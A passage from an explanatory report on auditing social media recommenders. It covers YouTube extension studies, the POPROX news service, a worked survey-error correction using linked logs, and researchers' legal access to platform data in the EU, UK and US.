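Logs alone would not have shown that the viewers already held these attitudes, and a survey alone would have relied on people to remember and admit what they watched. This study is also more informative about cause than Meta's because the attitudes came before the recorded viewing. The results are evidence against the idea that YouTube in 2020 commonly led unsuspecting viewers to extremist channels. But earlier YouTube viewing could have helped form the attitudes, and the results don't describe the system before 2019, when YouTube changed its recommendations to reduce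 borderline content. The extension also missed viewing in YouTube's phone app.

The Mozilla Foundation, which campaigns for an open internet, asked people to judge videos as they watched them. *YouTube Regrets* (2021) covers 37,380 volunteers who installed a browser extension with a button for reporting videos they regretted seeing. They sent 3,362 reports, and YouTube had recommended 71% of the reported videos.

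A YouTube executive said in 2018 that recommendations drove more than 70% of viewing time, so the 71% doesn't by itself count against the recommender. Regretted videos might have come from recommendations about as often as any others. Mozilla's better evidence is that volunteers were 40% more likely to regret a recommended video than one they had searched for. This comparison still depends on which videos they chose to report, and people who install a tool called RegretsReporter are probably more critical of YouTube than most users.

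Mozilla used a stronger design in *Does This Button Work?* (2022). Its extension added a button to videos that let 22,722 volunteers reject a recommendation. Clicking the button sent YouTube one of four signals, or none, depending on the volunteer's randomly assigned group. The researchers then checked how often YouTube recommended similar videos.

| Signal sent to YouTube | Unwanted recommendations prevented |
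|---|---|
| "Don't recommend channel" | 43% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% |
| "Dislike" | 12% |
| "Not interested" | 11% |

The volunteers had rejected the videos themselves, so the researchers didn't have to guess what was unwanted. The random assignment also makes comparisons between the signals fair. The volunteers were still unrepresentative, but that matters less here because YouTube probably handles a critic's button press much like anyone else's.

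### A news service for experiments

Researchers who build their own recommender, rather than observing somebody else's through an extension, can also record why it selected each item and change it at random. *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us* (Higley, Burke and colleagues, 2025) describes POPROX, a service funded by the US National Science Foundation that has emailed personalised newsletters of Associated Press articles to subscribers since January 2025.

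POPROX subscribers agree to take part in research when they join, so a team with a new ranking method doesn't have to recruit people or obtain consent again. The service can also survey them. Each subscriber rates 14 news topics on a five-point scale from "Not at all interested" to "Very interested" and can change the ratings at any time. POPROX stores these ratings, the articles its system selected for the person and the person's clicks under one ID. An auditor could randomly vary how much weight the ranking gives to the ratings and to past clicks, then ask readers which newsletters they valued.

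The main difficulty is keeping people subscribed. Higley and colleagues found that even a non-commercial service faces commercial pressures, because an experiment needs readers and people unsubscribe from dull newsletters. They had no click data at the start, so they trained their first model on a public dataset from another news service. That model used only headlines, and there was no obvious way to include the topic ratings. The team added a second ranking based on the ratings and merged the two, but they had no established way to check that the merged ranking matched what people wanted, and relied largely on reading the results themselves.

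Findings from POPROX apply most directly to its own daily email of agency news. That email has no endless scroll or videos from strangers, so studying it can't show how TikTok's feed affects users. POPROX is better suited to general questions, such as whether readers are happier when a recommender follows their ratings or their clicks.

### Correcting a large survey with a small linked sample

Linked data costs much more per person than a plain survey. An auditor can therefore link logs for only a few hundred respondents, measure how often they answer wrongly, and use that error rate to correct everyone else's answers.

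Suppose 10,000 people answer a survey and 12% say they saw self-harm content in their feed last week. Another 500 people answer the same question and donate a full record of their feed for that week, which reviewers label.

| Linked respondents | Said yes | Said no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record contains self-harm content | 100 | 25 | 125 |
| Record contains none | 15 | 360 | 375 |

The sensitivity is 100 ÷ 125 = 80%, and the false-yes rate is 15 ÷ 375 = 4%. With the correction for false answers given earlier, the survey's 12% becomes:

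(0.12 − 0.04) ÷ (0.80 − 0.04) = 10.5%

Neither source gives this figure on its own. The survey's 12% includes false yeses, and the donors' rate of 25% is too high for the population because the donors in this example use the app more than most people.

The auditor can apply the shares in the table's columns to the whole survey only if the linked group is a random part of the survey sample, or if weights make it resemble one. Among the linked respondents, 87% of those who said yes had seen the content, as had 6.5% of those who said no. Applying these shares to the survey gives 0.12 × 0.87 + 0.88 × 0.065, or about 16%. The shares are wrong for the survey because they depend on how common the content is, and it was more common among donors.

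The three numbers in the correction are estimates, each with its own sampling error. To find how much each error adds to the uncertainty in the corrected rate, the auditor multiplies the number's standard error by how much the corrected rate changes per unit change in that number. This multiplier is 1 ÷ 0.76 = 1.32 for the reported rate, (1 − 0.105) ÷ 0.76 = 1.18 for the false-yes rate, and only 0.105 ÷ 0.76 = 0.14 for the sensitivity.

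| Estimate | Value | Standard error (points) | Error passed on to the corrected rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey's reported rate | 12% | 0.32 | 0.43 |
| False-yes rate | 4% | 1.01 | 1.19 |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 3.58 | 0.50 |

The errors are independent, so the auditor adds their squares and takes the square root, which gives a combined standard error of 1.36 points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 times that on either side of the estimate, from roughly 7.9% to 13.2%. The survey alone would have given 12% with a margin of only 0.6 points, but that margin ignores wrong answers.

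Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the 375 people who hadn't seen the content, so any extra money would be better spent on linking more people than on a larger survey. Surveying 100,000 people instead of 10,000 would narrow the margin only from 2.7 points to 2.5, while linking 2,000 people instead of 500 would narrow it to 1.5.

With a smaller linked sample or rarer content, the interval can be lopsided and this approximation becomes poor. The auditor can then redraw both samples thousands of times, picking respondents at random with replacement, and repeat the correction each time. The middle 95% of the results is the interval. If the donors are weighted or the labelling needs its own adjustment, each repetition should include those steps too.

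The interval doesn't cover the error that arises if people who donate their logs answer more carefully than people who don't. If the false-yes rate outside the linked sample were 6% instead of 4%, for example, the corrected rate would be 8.1%. To check for this, the auditor can estimate the error rates separately for heavy and light users, or for older and younger ones. If the rates vary a lot between these groups, they probably also vary between donors and everyone else, and the auditor should correct each group separately.

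The records may also be incomplete. Suppose 5 of the 15 apparent false yeses came from people who had seen the content on a second account whose data they didn't donate. Moving those 5 to the top row changes the false-yes rate to 2.7% and the sensitivity to 81%, which raises the corrected rate to 11.9%. Gaps in the log can therefore make the auditor's corrected rate too low.

### Legal access in the European Union

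The European Union's Digital Services Act gives researchers two routes to data from platforms with more than 45 million users in the EU. Under Article 40(12), researchers apply to the platform for public data, such as posts anyone can see. Article 40(4) covers data that platforms keep private. Researchers need this private data for linked studies, because public posts don't show what appeared in any one person's feed.

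Under Article 40(4), a national regulator called a Digital Services Coordinator vets the researchers and then sends the platform a "reasoned request" for the data. The coordinator in the country where the platform is established makes the final decision. For most large platforms, that is Ireland's Coimisiún na Meán. Its *Vetted Researcher Data Access* lists seven conditions. For instance, applicants must be independent of commercial interests, show that they can keep the data secure, and need it to study a "systemic risk" in the EU or measures against one.

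The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) sets out the detailed rules. It gives examples of data that researchers can request, including individual users' histories of exposure and engagement, data used to personalise recommendations, and the results of A/B tests, which compare versions of a product on randomly chosen users. A platform can object that it doesn't have the data, but commercial considerations don't automatically justify a refusal. Platforms also shouldn't restrict researchers' analytical tools, partly so that researchers can combine the data with other sources. A team could therefore survey consenting users and request the same people's exposure histories, if it could also satisfy data protection law.

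The regulation doesn't mention internal user surveys, but its list gives only examples, and a company's surveys of teenagers' bad experiences are plainly relevant to a risk to minors. Researchers therefore have a good argument that they can request the results. A platform might reply that a survey isn't "data" in the sense the law intends. Annabell (2026), in *Regulating a floating signifier*, points out that neither the Act nor the regulation defines the word. Amazon and Booking.com argued that it should mean only raw quantitative datasets, and Meta argued that companies shouldn't have to create new data.

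A file of BEEF answers would pass both of those tests, since it is a quantitative dataset that already exists. The companies' narrow reading would make it harder to get slide decks and researchers' written conclusions, and Meta's argument would count against a request to run a new survey. Researchers also have to know that a survey exists before they can ask for it. Platforms must publish catalogues of their data, but the regulation doesn't require the catalogues to be complete, and researchers can request data that isn't listed.

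Nobody has yet tested these arguments successfully. Coordinators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Bruns (2026) reports in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* that Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS told a conference in September that coordinators had approved none.

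Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) describe one of the rejections in *If at first you don't succeed*. On 28 October 2025, the day the portal opened, their team applied for TikTok data about paid political content around Romania's presidential election. They learned in February that they had failed five of the seven conditions. Their proof that they worked at universities was rejected because the documents weren't in an official language of the Irish regulator. Goanta and Iamnitchi advise treating an application as a legal procedure that needs the university's lawyers and security staff from the start. A small survey team would struggle to do that.

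Platforms differ widely in how often they approve researchers' applications for public data. According to Bruns, X had rejected about three quarters of the applications in a tracker that relies on researchers' own reports, while TikTok had approved about three quarters. The Commission has fined X, partly over researchers' access. In July 2026 it accepted X's plan to comply and gave the company six months to carry it out, according to Executive Digest's *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE de transparência* (2026).

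### Legal access in Britain and the United States

In Britain, the regulator, Ofcom, can compel platforms to hand over data, but researchers can't. In February 2026, Ofcom sent notices to Meta, TikTok and X that asked, among other things, how many users had been exposed to harmful content. The companies challenged the notices in court. Meta saw no clearly defined regulatory purpose in them, while Ofcom said it needed the figures to judge whether the new online safety regime was working (Stanciuc, *Meta, TikTok and X challenge Ofcom over Online Safety Act data demands*, 2026). The High Court ruled for Ofcom on 30 October (The Straits Times, *Meta, TikTok, X lose legal challenge against British watchdog over online safety*, 2026).

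The ruling matters for survey audits because Ofcom asked for a number of people as well as a share of views. Ofcom could compare the share of people who saw the content, according to the companies' logs, with answers to its own survey of online experiences. The two sources would cover different people, so this wouldn't be a linked study, and the companies' figures would still depend on how they labelled content.

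British researchers may later get their own route to platform data. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets the government set one up, but Boutopoulou (2026) explains in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* that an independent body to manage access would still need decisions on its funding, governance and technical design. Boutopoulou was lead author of the expert taskforce report that recommended such a body in September 2026. Gardener (2026) reports in *Taskforce publishes final report on improving access to social media data* that the taskforce also wants clearer rules for scraping and a standard process for data donation, which would help linked studies sooner.

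The United States has no equivalent of Article 40. Senators have reintroduced the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, which would give researchers access, but it isn't law. More information has come out through lawsuits, because a court can order a company to give internal documents to the other side. BEEF's detailed results are public largely because they became a court exhibit. European researchers may still have to argue for access to this kind of survey.

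But the parties to a lawsuit look for evidence that helps them win, and they release documents rather than datasets that others can reanalyse. Courts can also keep exhibits secret, and a settlement like Meta's can end a trial before all the evidence comes out.
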